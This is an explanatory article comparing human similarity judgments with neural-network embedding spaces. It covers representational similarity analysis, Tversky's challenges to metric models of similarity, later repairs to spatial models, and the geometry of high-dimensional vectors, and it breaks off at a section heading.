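# How people and neural networks organise concepts, and why high-dimensional representations are hard to interpret

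## What a concept space is, and what it means for two of them to match

A concept space describes concepts geometrically. Each item that a person or machine can tell apart is a point, similar items are close together, and a category such as "bird" is a region. Psychologists have fitted such spaces to people's judgments of similarity for more than half a century. AI researchers get them from artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units with adjustable connections. A network represents each word or picture as a long list of numbers, which can be used as the coordinates of a point.

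Both fields therefore describe concepts using the same kind of space, but it is hard to find out whether the two spaces match. A current language model's space has thousands of dimensions, so nobody can look at it directly, and researchers have to infer a person's space from behaviour. The match matters to anyone who puts human labels on a model's internal states, because a label such as "dishonesty" implies a human boundary and human expectations about what lies nearby. If the model's space is organised differently, the label can fit every example checked and still mislead people about the next one.

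### How words, pictures and judgments become points

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A network's representation of an item is the vector it uses for that item. An embedding is a set of vectors, one per item, whose relations to one another carry information about the items. Researchers once wrote such vectors by hand, scoring "dog" high on "furry" and low on "metallic", but now training produces them. Meta's Llama 3 uses 4,096 numbers for each word or word fragment, and OpenAI's GPT-3 uses 12,288, according to Quanta Magazine's *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean*.

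In a language model, the numbers start out random. The model predicts the next word in a vast number of passages, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more probable. "I hired a pet sitter to feed my" could end in "dog" or "cat" but is unlikely to end in "chair". Over many such sentences, training adjusts the numbers for "dog" and "cat" in similar ways, so the two words end up close together. No one chooses what each number in the list stands for, and often a number doesn't stand for anything a person could name.

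A picture enters a network as a list of pixel values. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the values by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, often one that turns negative totals into zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs. The outputs of all the units in one layer, listed in order, are that layer's vector for the picture. In a language model, the vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, then changes through the layers depending on the words around it.

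We can't read such a list off a person, so psychologists ask people to rate how alike two things are, or to pick the odd one out of three. If people shown a dog, a cat and some third thing nearly always pick the third thing, dogs and cats must be similar for them. These judgments can be turned into a table of how dissimilar each pair of items is. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* (2024) contains such a table, built from odd-one-out choices among 256 visual patterns. Multidimensional scaling can then turn the table into a space by giving each item a point and moving the points until the distances between them fit the table as well as they can. The resulting space is a model fitted to people's judgments, and it assumes that those judgments behave like distances, an assumption the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected.

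Fitting the space from people's judgments is useful even when the physical facts are known exactly, because equal physical differences may not look equal to a person. Gärdenfors and Holmqvist (1994), in *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces*, used a graphics program that draws seashells from three numbers: how fast the spiral widens, how fast it climbs along its axis, and how fast the opening grows. Their pilot studies with human subjects found a perceptual space of shells that also had three dimensions, but its distances were a transformed version of those in the program.

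### Distance, angle and neighbours

"Close" in such a space usually means close in the ordinary Euclidean sense. For two vectors $x$ and $y$ with $n$ entries each, the distance is

$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{(x_1-y_1)^2 + \dots + (x_n-y_n)^2}.$$

This is Pythagoras's theorem with more terms. AI researchers often prefer cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as seen from the origin (the point where all coordinates are zero):

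$$\cos(x,y) = \frac{x_1y_1 + \dots + x_ny_n}{|x|\,|y|},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of $x$. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, whatever their lengths, and 0 for two at a right angle. An item's nearest neighbour is the item closest to it by whichever measure is in use. The choice of measure can change the answer, as an example below will show.

### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has given the fullest account of concepts as regions in a space with meaningful axes. His conceptual spaces consist of "quality dimensions", each with its own shape, such as a half-line starting at zero for weight or a circle for hue. He proposes that a natural category is a convex region, which means that if two points belong to it, so does every point between them. For example, if two shades are both green, a shade halfway between them should also be green.

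Convexity follows if every category has a prototype, or best example, and people assign each new item to the category with the nearest prototype. The points closer to prototype $p$ than to prototype $q$ satisfy $|x-p|^2 < |x-q|^2$. The squared terms in $x$ cancel, which leaves a linear inequality, so these points form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A category is the overlap of several half-spaces, one for each rival prototype, and an overlap of half-spaces is always convex. Gärdenfors and Holmqvist take the prototype to be the average of the examples a person has seen, so a new example slightly shifts both the prototype and the borders with neighbouring categories. They also describe a variant with prototypical areas of different sizes, because "duck" covers far more varied birds than "ostrich".

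Chella, Frixione and Lieto (2017), in *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind*, suggest laying a space of this kind over an opaque neural network so that people could interpret it. The difficulty is that Gärdenfors starts from dimensions that already mean something, like hue and weight, whereas the numbers in a trained network aren't guaranteed to mean anything.

### Why raw coordinates do not compare

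Swapping two units in one layer of a trained network, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves every output unchanged but exchanges two entries in that layer's vector for each item. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings, and nothing makes two networks that start from different random weights arrive at the same one.

Similarly, the next layer's weights can be adjusted to compensate for a rotation. If that layer multiplies a vector $x$ by a table of weights $W$, then rotating the vector by $R$ and using the weights $WR^{-1}$ gives the same result, since $(WR^{-1})(Rx) = Wx$. An ordinary layer of units could not always produce the rotated vectors, but if they were supplied another way, the rest of the network would compute the same results. Rotation also preserves all distances between vectors.

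Here are three items in two spaces of two units each.

| | Space A | Space B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | (5, 2) |
| cat | (1, 6) | (1, 5) |
| car | (11, 1) | (11, 10) |
| distance from dog to cat | 5 | 5 |
| distance from dog to car | 10 | 10 |
| distance from cat to car | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The coordinates have little in common. In space A the second unit takes the same value for dog and car, but neither unit in space B does. Subtracting dog's coordinates in one space from its coordinates in the other would be meaningless. The distances still agree in every row because space B is space A rotated by about 53 degrees and then shifted.

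The turn leaves cosine similarity unchanged, but the slide changes it by moving the points relative to the origin. In space A, the cosine between dog and cat is 0.81 and between dog and car is 0.77. In space B, these values are 0.55 and 0.94. Dog's nearest neighbour by angle therefore changes from cat to car, even though the distances between the points are unchanged. Anyone who reports that two spaces share their neighbours has to specify the measure and the origin.

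Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares tables of distances instead of coordinates. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, introduced it because they wanted to test network models against brain recordings and had no way to match the units of a model to the channels of a scanner. A researcher shows both systems the same items, computes the distance or another dissimilarity between every two items within each system, and then correlates the two tables. For spaces A and B the correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if every distance in B were twice as long. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that matching units or channels directly is difficult and generally requires a separate experiment, which RSA makes unnecessary.

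Tables of distances make it possible to compare very different systems. A table for 24 objects holds 276 distances, whether they come from scalp electrodes, a brain scanner or a layer of an image network. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) compares all three this way. Many such comparisons use Spearman correlation, which depends only on the rank order of the distances, so a high score is easier to get. A space with distances of 9, 10 and 11 would match space A perfectly by rank, even though it puts a dog almost as far from a cat as from a car.

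### Can two minds share a position?

Philosophers were arguing about the same difficulty before RSA had a name. Paul Churchland defends what his critics called state-space semantics. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) describes a concept as a salient point, region or trajectory in a space whose axes are the activities of neurons. Two concepts are supposed to be similar when they occupy similar positions in the same space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in their 1992 book *Holism* that this only postpones the question of what makes concepts similar, because it doesn't say when two people have the same space. At the least, the spaces must have the same dimensions, and to decide whether two dimensions mean the same thing, you must already know what sameness of meaning is. Brains differ in their number of neurons, and networks in their units and inputs, so on this argument they have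 no common space in which their concepts could share a position.

Churchland answered in 1998 by no longer relying on the axes. In his new version, which Shea (2003) quotes in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, a point gets its content from its position relative to the other contentful points, together with its causal links to stable features of the outside world. Two spaces with no axis in common can have the same relations among their points, as spaces A and B do. Churchland needed evidence that trained networks come to share these relations, so he turned to an experiment by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell.

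Laakso and Cottrell first presented this work at a conference in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and published a longer article in 2000. They trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Each sample was a set of light measurements at different wavelengths, and the networks received it in one of four encodings, which the two researchers compare to the sense organs of four species. One encoding gave 12 measurements as decimals, another wrote them as 96 binary digits, and a third spread each measurement over five units. The "sequential" encoding replaced the measurements with the sample's catalogue number, from 001 to 627, given digit by digit. These numbers still carried some information about colour because the catalogue was ordered by colour. After training, Laakso and Cottrell recorded the values of the hidden units, the layer between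 input and output, for every sample. They then computed the distances between all pairs of samples in each network and correlated these lists of distances between networks.

Five networks with the same encoding and different random starts correlated above 0.87 with one another. Networks with different encodings of the light measurements correlated above 0.8, though the sequential ones agreed somewhat less with the rest. A further experiment used two encodings and varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task, while those with 3 to 10 had an average correlation of 0.934 with others that used the same encoding. Their correlation with the raw inputs was only 0.2 to 0.3, so training had produced the shared arrangement. Shea describes the 2000 article as comparing the rank order of distances, with the same outcome.

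Distances can therefore match across networks with different numbers of units, and sometimes they do, but it is less clear how much such a match shows. Suppose that two networks group the five colours into five tight clusters of equal size, and that the clusters' positions in one network are unrelated to their positions in the other. About a fifth of all pairs of samples then lie inside a single cluster, at a distance near zero in both networks. The other four fifths lie between clusters, at distances with some average $m$ and, say, a standard deviation of $0.2m$ in each network. The correlation between the two networks' distances over all pairs is then $0.16/(0.16 + 0.8 \times 0.04)$, or about 0.83. Most of a score like 0.87 could therefore come from agreement on the five colour names, which the training had forced on every network.

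The result was also poor in the hardest test, which used the sequential encoding. Before training, its distance table was nearly unrelated to those of the three encodings of the light measurements. Those three were already related to each other. The decimal and five-unit tables were almost identical, and the binary one correlated with them at about 0.6. In the second experiment, networks with the sequential encoding correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on the measurements, which is far from a shared space. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low figure to shorter training. They may be right, because tight colour clusters shared by both networks would ordinarily be enough to produce a higher correlation.

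Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, object instead that Churchland had answered a question about brain states when they had asked one about meaning. The axes of a neural space are neurons, whereas those of a semantic space are properties, so the meaning of a position or distance depends on which properties are chosen. If a space of faces used the weight of the face's owner instead of the width of the nose, its distances would no longer predict which faces look alike. Two people might also place rocks identically on hard–soft, black–white and heavy–light, while one of them has a further dimension of animacy and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. Fodor and Lepore think it plain that matching on the shared axes isn't enough for the two to share the concept of a rock.

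A related worry is called the problem of collateral information. Two people know different things about their grandmothers, so if everything a person knows helps to fix a concept's position, their concepts of "grandmother" will lie far apart. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* (Calvo Garzón, 2003) raises this objection to Churchland's use of the colour experiment, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a deep problem for any theory that defines meaning by relations between brain states.

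Shea takes a middle position that seems about right. He locates content in clusters. The arrangement of points shows which inputs a network treats as one kind, and each cluster gets its content from what its members have in common in the world. On this view, two networks can share a concept even if its cluster has different neighbours in each, so they can share concepts without matching in all their distances. Fodor and Lepore would reply that this leaves sameness of content unexplained. The dispute matters in practice because asking whether a person and a network have the same concepts combines several questions, only some of which experiments can answer.

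### Five ways for two spaces to match

Shared organisation between two concept spaces can mean any of the following.

- Same groups: both spaces put the same items together, dog with cat and car apart. Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, describes categorising as treating different things as the same, and here two systems treat the same things as the same.
- Same neighbours: each item has the same closest items in both spaces. In spaces A and B the nearest neighbour of car, by distance, is dog. A space in which it was cat could keep the groups and fail this test. The mutual nearest-neighbour score measures this sense.
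- Same distances: the two distance tables agree throughout, apart from an overall change of scale. This is what RSA is after, as is a related score called centered kernel alignment.
- Same dimensions: items vary along the same meaningful axes in both spaces, for instance size or animacy, and have corresponding positions on each.
- Same use: the positions have the same effects on behaviour, so that a given change of position alters what one system does in the way it alters what the other does.

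If two concept spaces have identical distances between items, they also have identical neighbours, and identical groups under any rule that sorts items by relative distance. Identical groups or neighbours do not guarantee identical distances. When the distances match only approximately, the neighbours and groups may differ, because the many large distances between unlike things can dominate the correlation between the two spaces even when the small distances that determine nearest neighbours disagree. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) extends RSA for a related reason, using summaries that can shift from exact geometry towards topology.

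Whether two spaces share dimensions is a separate question from whether their distances match. Spaces A and B have equal distances, but no unit in one corresponds to a unit in the other. Some rotation would line them up, but the distances don't determine which of the many possible axes count as meaningful dimensions. Conversely, two people may both think of animals in terms of size and fierceness but give fierceness very different weight, so they share dimensions but disagree about distances.

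Use is the hardest to establish because a table of distances doesn't show it. Fodor and Lepore imagine a set of neurons whose activity makes an animal flee, embedded unchanged in a larger brain where the same activity has another function or none. Shea notes a subtler version of the problem inside ordinary networks: a large distance in one part of a layer may have almost no effect on the next layer, while a small one elsewhere has a large effect. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that researchers who compare brains with image networks by RSA can draw wrong conclusions about mechanism if they don't distinguish distances from use. Finding out what a position does requires changing it and observing the effect on behaviour.

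## Arguments and experiments on whether human concepts form a space

Multidimensional scaling represents items as points in a space, based on how similar the items are. *The analysis of proximities* (Shepard, 1962) described a computer program that does this without being given any distances between the points. Shepard assumed only that similarity falls as distance grows, by some fixed but unknown rule. If people find a robin more like a sparrow than like a penguin, the program tries to put "robin" closer to "sparrow" than to "penguin". It looks for the fewest dimensions in which the points can satisfy all such comparisons.

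Rank order is enough to map the items because there are so many pairs to compare. Twenty items form 190 pairs, but only 40 numbers are needed to place them on a plane. Ranking the 190 distances constrains those 40 numbers so tightly that hardly any point can move far without changing the ranking.

The method's weakness is that it produces a layout for any data. A layout fits poorly when it ranks pairs of items in the wrong order of distance, and adding dimensions can always remove these errors. In 19 dimensions, 20 points can reproduce any ranking of the distances between them. A map made from someone's judgments is therefore weak evidence that the person's concepts form a space. Checking whether the judgments follow the rules that distances obey is more informative. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* presents a recent method for drawing geometric conclusions directly from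 choices about which of two items is more like a third, without first placing the items in a space.

### Tversky's tests of the axioms

Any distance $\delta$ obeys three axioms:

- Minimality: $\delta(a,b) \ge \delta(a,a) = 0$. Nothing is closer to an item than the item itself, and every item is at distance zero from itself.
- Symmetry: $\delta(a,b) = \delta(b,a)$.
- The triangle inequality: $\delta(a,b) + \delta(b,c) \ge \delta(a,c)$. A detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

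In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) treated the metric axioms as predictions about how people judge similarity. One axiom, minimality, implies that all objects are equally similar to themselves. When people see two identical stimuli, they answer "same" more reliably for some stimuli than for others, and in recognition experiments they mistake some objects for another object more often than they identify them correctly. These results count against minimality only if the probability of a response is a fair measure of similarity, and Tversky called the axiom only "somewhat problematic".

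Tversky argued against symmetry at much greater length. He and Itamar Gati chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, and asked 69 Israeli students which order they preferred when stating the similarity. All but three preferred "North Korea is similar to China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students then rated the pairs from 1 (no similarity) to 20, with the order of the countries reversed between groups. Here are some of the average ratings from Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity*, to within about a tenth of a point.

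| More prominent country | Other country | How similar the first is to the second | How similar the second is to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA | Mexico | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| China | North Korea | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Belgium | Luxembourg | 15.5 | 16.1 |
| Japan | Philippines | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| West Germany | Austria | 15.6 | 15.2 |

In the first three pairs, students rated the lesser-known country as more similar to the better-known one than the reverse, as Tversky expected. The last two pairs show the opposite. Across all pairs and students, ratings were an average of 0.42 points higher in the expected direction, a difference that is statistically reliable but small on a 20-point scale.

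This could be a fact about English or Hebrew sentences, in which the famous thing naturally comes second, rather than about concepts. An experiment by Yoav Cohen and Tversky is harder to explain that way, because nobody had to compose a sentence. They flashed two block letters on a noisy screen, one after the other, for about a millisecond each, and 32 people pressed a key to say whether the letters were identical. One letter served as a known standard. People wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, but in 12.4% when the other letter contained the standard. A general preference for answering "same" would have raised both figures.

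The triangle inequality is harder to test because ratings have no natural zero. In Tversky's example, adapted from William James, Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba resembled Soviet Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not alike at all. If the dissimilarities are 2 for Jamaica and Cuba, 3 for Cuba and Russia, and 10 for Jamaica and Russia, they violate the inequality, because 2 + 3 is less than 10. But without a natural zero, one may add 5 to each rating, and the results satisfy the inequality, because 7 + 8 is not less than 15. Tversky therefore presented the example as a reason for doubt rather than a refutation. However, adding a large constant to every dissimilarity makes them all more nearly equal, and many nearly equal distances need many dimensions.

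Data on numbers show the same pattern. Shepard himself later worked with Phipps Arabie on a method that explains similarity by overlapping groups, each with a weight. Two items are more similar the more heavily weighted the groups they share. Applied to the digits 0 to 9, the method gave the greatest weight, 0.305, to a group of powers of two, {2, 4, 8}, and the next greatest, 0.288, to a group of large numbers, {6, 7, 8, 9}. So 8 is like 2 for one reason and like 7 for another, while 2 and 7 have no group in common. If 2 and 7 were both close to 8 on a map, they couldn't be very far from each other.

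### How context changes an item's neighbours

Tversky's context experiments are the most directly relevant to whether two spaces can share neighbours, because they suggest that an item may have no fixed nearest neighbour. He asked 35 students which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, and asked another 35 the same question with Norway in place of Poland.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
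|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Austria's closest match changed from Sweden to Hungary. Tversky argued that this happened because people sort the set into groups and then give more weight to the properties they grouped by. When other students divided each set of four countries into two pairs, 60% paired Austria with Sweden in the first set, and 96% paired it with Hungary in the second.

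Some of this swing may be vote-splitting, however. Anyone who thought of Austria as a western neutral country had one good option in the first set and two in the second. If we add the votes by political bloc, the Nordic share fell from 49% for Sweden alone to 40% for the two Nordic countries together, and the communist share rose from 51% to 60%, a shift of about three people in a group of 35. This could be a real effect of context, but it is far smaller than the reversal makes it look.

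Another experiment avoids the problem because people rated pairs one at a time. All the pairs were neighbouring countries on the same continent. Some students rated only American or only European pairs, while others rated a mixed list. Tversky predicted higher ratings in the mixed list, where "both American" is worth noticing because it is true of only some pairs. Ratings rose for 11 of the 16 pairs, and the average change across all 16 was a rise of 0.57 points. Nearly all of the rise came from the American pairs, which gained about 1.0 point on average, whereas the European pairs gained 0.14. The rating for Sweden and Norway fell by two points. Context does seem to affect the ratings, but this experiment only weakly supports Tversky's explanation of how.

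### The contrast model

Tversky proposed replacing points with sets. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features that a person associates with items $a$ and $b$, then

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A).$$

$A \cap B$ contains the features that both items have, $A - B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B - A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how salient a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights that can vary with the task. Tversky assumed that people who are asked "how similar is $a$ to $b$?" concentrate on $a$, the subject of the comparison, so $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$.

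Take North Korea and China with some made-up numbers. Let the shared features have salience 10, those of China alone 8 and those of North Korea alone 3, since the students knew less about North Korea. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.4$,

$$S(\text{North Korea, China}) = 10 - 0.8 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4,$$
$$S(\text{China, North Korea}) = 10 - 0.8 \times 8 - 0.4 \times 3 = 2.4.$$

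China's many distinctive features count more when China is the subject of the comparison than when it is the other term. When the question is how similar the two are to each other, one would expect $\alpha = \beta$, in which case the asymmetry disappears.

The model also explains a finding that is hard to explain with any theory that gives each pair a single distance. Thirty students chose which pair was more similar, West and East Germany or Ceylon and Nepal, and 67% chose the Germanys. Another thirty chose which pair was more different, and 70% of them also chose the Germanys. Tversky suggested that people give common features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. The students knew of many features that the two Germanys shared and many that they didn't, so the pair could be judged both more similar and more different than Ceylon and Nepal.

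For a more direct test, Tversky had 40 students list the characteristics of 12 vehicles, from bus to sled, and 48 others rate how similar the vehicles were. Counting common and distinctive features predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.72, and accounting for how many people mentioned each feature raised this to 0.87. This is good evidence that features matter, though it doesn't show that a spatial model would have done worse.

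The contrast model's success comes with a lot of flexibility. Unless an experimenter fixes the features beforehand, the features, their salience and the three weights can all be adjusted. The model even includes some distance models as special cases. With $\theta = 0$ and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, dissimilarity is the total salience of the features that only one item has, and this obeys all three axioms if saliences are additive. But this flexibility doesn't guarantee a good description. In *Commonalities and Distinctions in Featural Stimulus Representations*, Navarro and Lee compared four feature models on judgments of 16 nations, with a penalty for complexity. They found that both common and distinctive features mattered, but that Tversky's formula didn't combine them in a suitable way.

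### Krumhansl and Nosofsky repair the space

Carol Krumhansl's reply in 1978 kept the points and changed the rule for reading similarity off them. In her distance–density model, people find it harder to see two items as alike when there are many others around them. The dissimilarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$D(a,b) = d(a,b) + u\,\rho(a) + v\,\rho(b),$$

where $d$ is ordinary distance, $\rho$ is the density of other points around an item, and $u$ and $v$ are weights. If $u$ is greater than $v$, the item in the sparser region is more similar to the one in the denser region than the other way round. That would suit prototypes surrounded by their variants. The formula also covers the Austrian case, because adding Norway makes Sweden's surroundings more crowded and so pushes Sweden away from Austria. And since an item's dissimilarity to itself is now $(u+v)\rho(a)$, it can differ from item to item,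 as the failures of minimality require.

Krumhansl's model doesn't explain the Jamaica and Russia example, however. The detour through Cuba adds the density around Cuba twice, once for each leg, while the direct route doesn't add it. As long as the weights aren't negative, density can only make the detour longer compared with the direct route, so the triangle inequality still holds. The model also needs two extra weights and a decision about which points count towards density. To explain context effects, those points have to be the items in the experiment, but to explain a lasting asymmetry between China and North Korea, it seems more natural to count all the countries a person knows.

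Robert Nosofsky's models of categorisation, from the 1980s and early 1990s, let attention stretch the space. Each dimension $m$ has a weight $w_m$, and the distance is

$$d(a,b) = \Big(\sum_m w_m\,|a_m - b_m|^r\Big)^{1/r},$$

where $r = 2$ gives the Euclidean kind and $r = 1$ simply adds up the differences. Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance. When a task makes colour important, the weight for colour goes up, and items that differ in colour move apart. For asymmetry, Nosofsky gave each item a bias, a number that makes people more or less inclined to match other things to it whatever the distance.

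Attention can account for the effect of context, and even for the Jamaica example, if people attend to location when they compare Jamaica with Cuba and to politics when they compare Cuba with Russia. But then each comparison uses a differently stretched space, and if the attention weights are held fixed, the triangle inequality applies again. The bias terms have a drawback too, since they add many free parameters. A map of 21 countries on a plane has 42 coordinates, and giving each country a bias adds 20 more parameters, because only the differences between biases matter. Rodgers and Thompson, in *Seriation and Multidimensional Scaling*, describe half a dozen ways of adding asymmetries to a symmetric component, including Krumhansl's.

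The asymmetries in similarity ratings hardly help to decide between feature models and spatial models. In the contrast model with additive saliences, $S(a,b) - S(b,a)$ equals $(\alpha - \beta)(f(B) - f(A))$. The corresponding difference in Krumhansl's model is $(u - v)(\rho(a) - \rho(b))$, and in Nosofsky's it is a difference of biases when similarities are on a logarithmic scale. Each model assigns every item a single number, called salience, density or bias, and derives the asymmetry from the difference between two items' numbers, so any of them could fit the country ratings.

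Tversky and Gati conceded that the effects were small and that a Euclidean map might be a very useful summary. They compared it to surveying, where plane geometry works well over short distances, but its success is not evidence that the earth is flat. A single table of human distances is an average over directions, contexts and wordings, so a network can fail to match it because the experimenter asked people and the network different questions. This problem is one reason for the recent interest in models of similarity that take context into account.

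### How many items can share a nearest neighbour

In 1986 Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson published an objection based on how many items can share the same nearest neighbour, which doesn't depend on asymmetry. If $a$ is the nearest neighbour of both $b$ and $c$, then $b$ and $c$ are at least as far from each other as either is from $a$. Since $bc$ is the longest side of the triangle $abc$, or ties for longest, the angle at $a$ is at least 60 degrees. Only six such angles fit around a point on a plane, so $a$ can be the nearest neighbour of at most six points, or five if there are no ties. In three dimensions the limit is 12.

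Judgments about categories can easily exceed this limit. When people rate how similar various fruits are to one another, and the list includes the word "fruit" itself, that word can end up as the nearest neighbour of nearly every other item. Apples and figs may have little in common, but both are closely related to "fruit". If "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of 20 fruits, a two-dimensional map has to misplace at least 14 of them.

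Ordinary sets of points don't come near even these limits, so Tversky and Hutchinson also used a stricter, statistical test. It uses a measure from *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes* (Tversky, Rinott and Newman, 1983). Each item is given a count of how many others have it as their nearest neighbour. The average count is always 1, but the average of the squared counts, called "centrality", is higher when a few items are the nearest neighbours of most of the others. For many points scattered at random along a line, a quarter have a count of zero, half have a count of one and a quarter have a count of two, so centrality is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 4 = 1.5$. For large random samples, centrality rises with the number of dimensions but stays below 2. If "fruit" is the nearest neighbour of all 20 fruits in a set, and one of them is the nearest neighbour of "fruit", centrality is $(20^2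 + 1)/21$, or about 19.

Tversky and Hutchinson applied such measures to 100 sets of data. Most of the perceptual sets, such as those for colours and sounds, stayed within the statistical bound. Many of the conceptual sets exceeded it, and the largest violations came from sets that included a focal item such as a category name. Rodgers and Thompson report that Tversky and Hutchinson averaged the two directions of each comparison in 39 asymmetric tables before the analysis, so asymmetry doesn't explain the result.

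Accounting for density makes the problem worse, because an item with 20 others close around it is in the most crowded part of the space, and Krumhansl's formula would increase its dissimilarity to all of them. A large bias for "fruit" would solve the problem, but it would only label the exception without explaining it.

Adding dimensions is a better answer. If "fruit" is at the origin and each of the 20 fruits is one unit along its own axis, then every fruit is at distance 1 from "fruit" and $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, from every other fruit, which is impossible in a plane. The statistical bound doesn't rule this out, because it assumes many points relative to the number of dimensions. Small samples in high-dimensional spaces can have a point that is the nearest neighbour of many others, as "fruit" is here, even when none of the points is a category name. Tversky and Hutchinson's result is therefore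 evidence against maps with two or three dimensions, but much weaker evidence against vectors with thousands of entries, like those in a language model. However, a space in which each fruit has its own axis is close to a list of features, so it gives only weak support to the view that concepts form a space.

The contrast between perceptual and conceptual data has held up as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't rule out spatial models of conceptual data. *Food, mammals, & countries* (2026) uses multidimensional scaling for all three domains in its title. It defends leaving "similarity" unspecified by arguing that a picture of an animal also brings its category to mind, which makes appearance and knowledge hard to separate. It also acknowledges that hybrid models, which combine continuous dimensions with overlapping features, may describe some of the data better.

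### Maps recovered from language

Even if people's judgments fit a space, the mind need not store anything like a map. Geography is a good test, because the true map is known and many psychologists think people have an internal copy of it. Neuroscientists have found place cells and grid cells, neurons whose firing depends on where an animal is. *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components* cites several proposals that the same system also organises abstract concepts.

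Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, tried to recover maps from text alone. They used models that learn what a word means from the contexts in which it appears. One well-known example is latent semantic analysis, which Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007) explain in *Topics in Semantic Representation*. It starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each document. A standard matrix factorisation then replaces each word's row with a shorter vector, usually a few hundred numbers long, and the cosine between two vectors predicts how closely people associate the words. Nothing in the procedure refers to places or directions. But cities that are close together often appear in the same texts, and cities that tend to appear together, or with similar words, get similar vectors.

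This was enough to recover large-scale geographical maps. The language models also accounted for the errors college-age adults made when judging the positions of cities, even when the adults made their estimates on a real map. *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* concludes that language experience can encode and reproduce cognitive maps without a dedicated spatial system. Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *A map of words*, extended the finding from countries to single cities, recovering spatial information about places such as underground stations.

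The direction of influence is less certain than this suggests, because the texts were written by people who have seen maps and travelled. If most writers imagine two cities as closer than they are, they may mention them together more often, and the text would then reflect their error. We would expect language to match people's errors whether it causes them or results from them. The models are also "non-spatial" only in the narrow sense that they don't use perception or navigation. They still represent cities as vectors, so they are not an argument against concept spaces in the broad sense.

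In a later experiment, reported in *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components*, Gatti, Anceresi and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the distances between cities. Real distance was the best predictor of their answers. Adding language improved the prediction, but adding information about time did not. So people probably combine what they have learned from maps or travel with what they have picked up from words. Their answers would fit on a map whichever source they came from, so being able to map someone's answers doesn't show how that person stores the information.

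## What mathematics shows about distance and direction in many dimensions

People learn most of what they know about distance on surfaces, where two numbers are enough to locate a city. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, warn that this experience misleads people about word vectors with 1,000 dimensions, 128, or even 10. The formulas for distance and angle are the same in any number of dimensions, but the values they give for unrelated items change so much that "near" and "in the middle" no longer mean what they do on a map.

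### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector of length 1 and another pointing in a random direction has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. If we turn the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the random vector. It averages 0 because positive and negative values are equally likely. The squares of all $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. Since the mean is 0, the standard deviation is the square root of that average.

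| Dimensions | Standard deviation of the cosine | Range containing 95% of random angles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 18° to 162° |
| 10 | 0.32 | 53° to 127° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 79° to 101° |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 86° to 94° |
| 12,288 | 0.01 | 89° to 91° |

A random point on a globe is more likely to be near the equator than near the poles, because there is more surface area there. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all the surface is close to the equator, whichever point is chosen as the pole. Two directions chosen at random are therefore almost always close to perpendicular. An angle of 80° between two directions would be unremarkable in three dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions it is strong evidence that they are related.

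The formula assumes that vectors point evenly in all directions, but in real models they often don't. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) computed the cosines between the vocabulary vectors of dozens of open language models. In many models the cosines cluster tightly around 0, but in others they average between 0.1 and 0.9. Nearly all the models in the second group use the same vectors for reading words and for predicting them, though some models in the first group do too. An average of 0.5 means that the vectors, scaled to length 1, share a common part of length about 0.7, since the average cosine is the square of that length. In such a model, a cosine of 0.5 between "dog" and "cat" would not be evidence that the words are related. Researchers have to take the chance baseline from random pairs in the same model or subtract the common part first. This unevenness is called anisotropy,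 and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a simple check of whether cosine is reliable for a given model.

### Two neighbours of one item can be strangers

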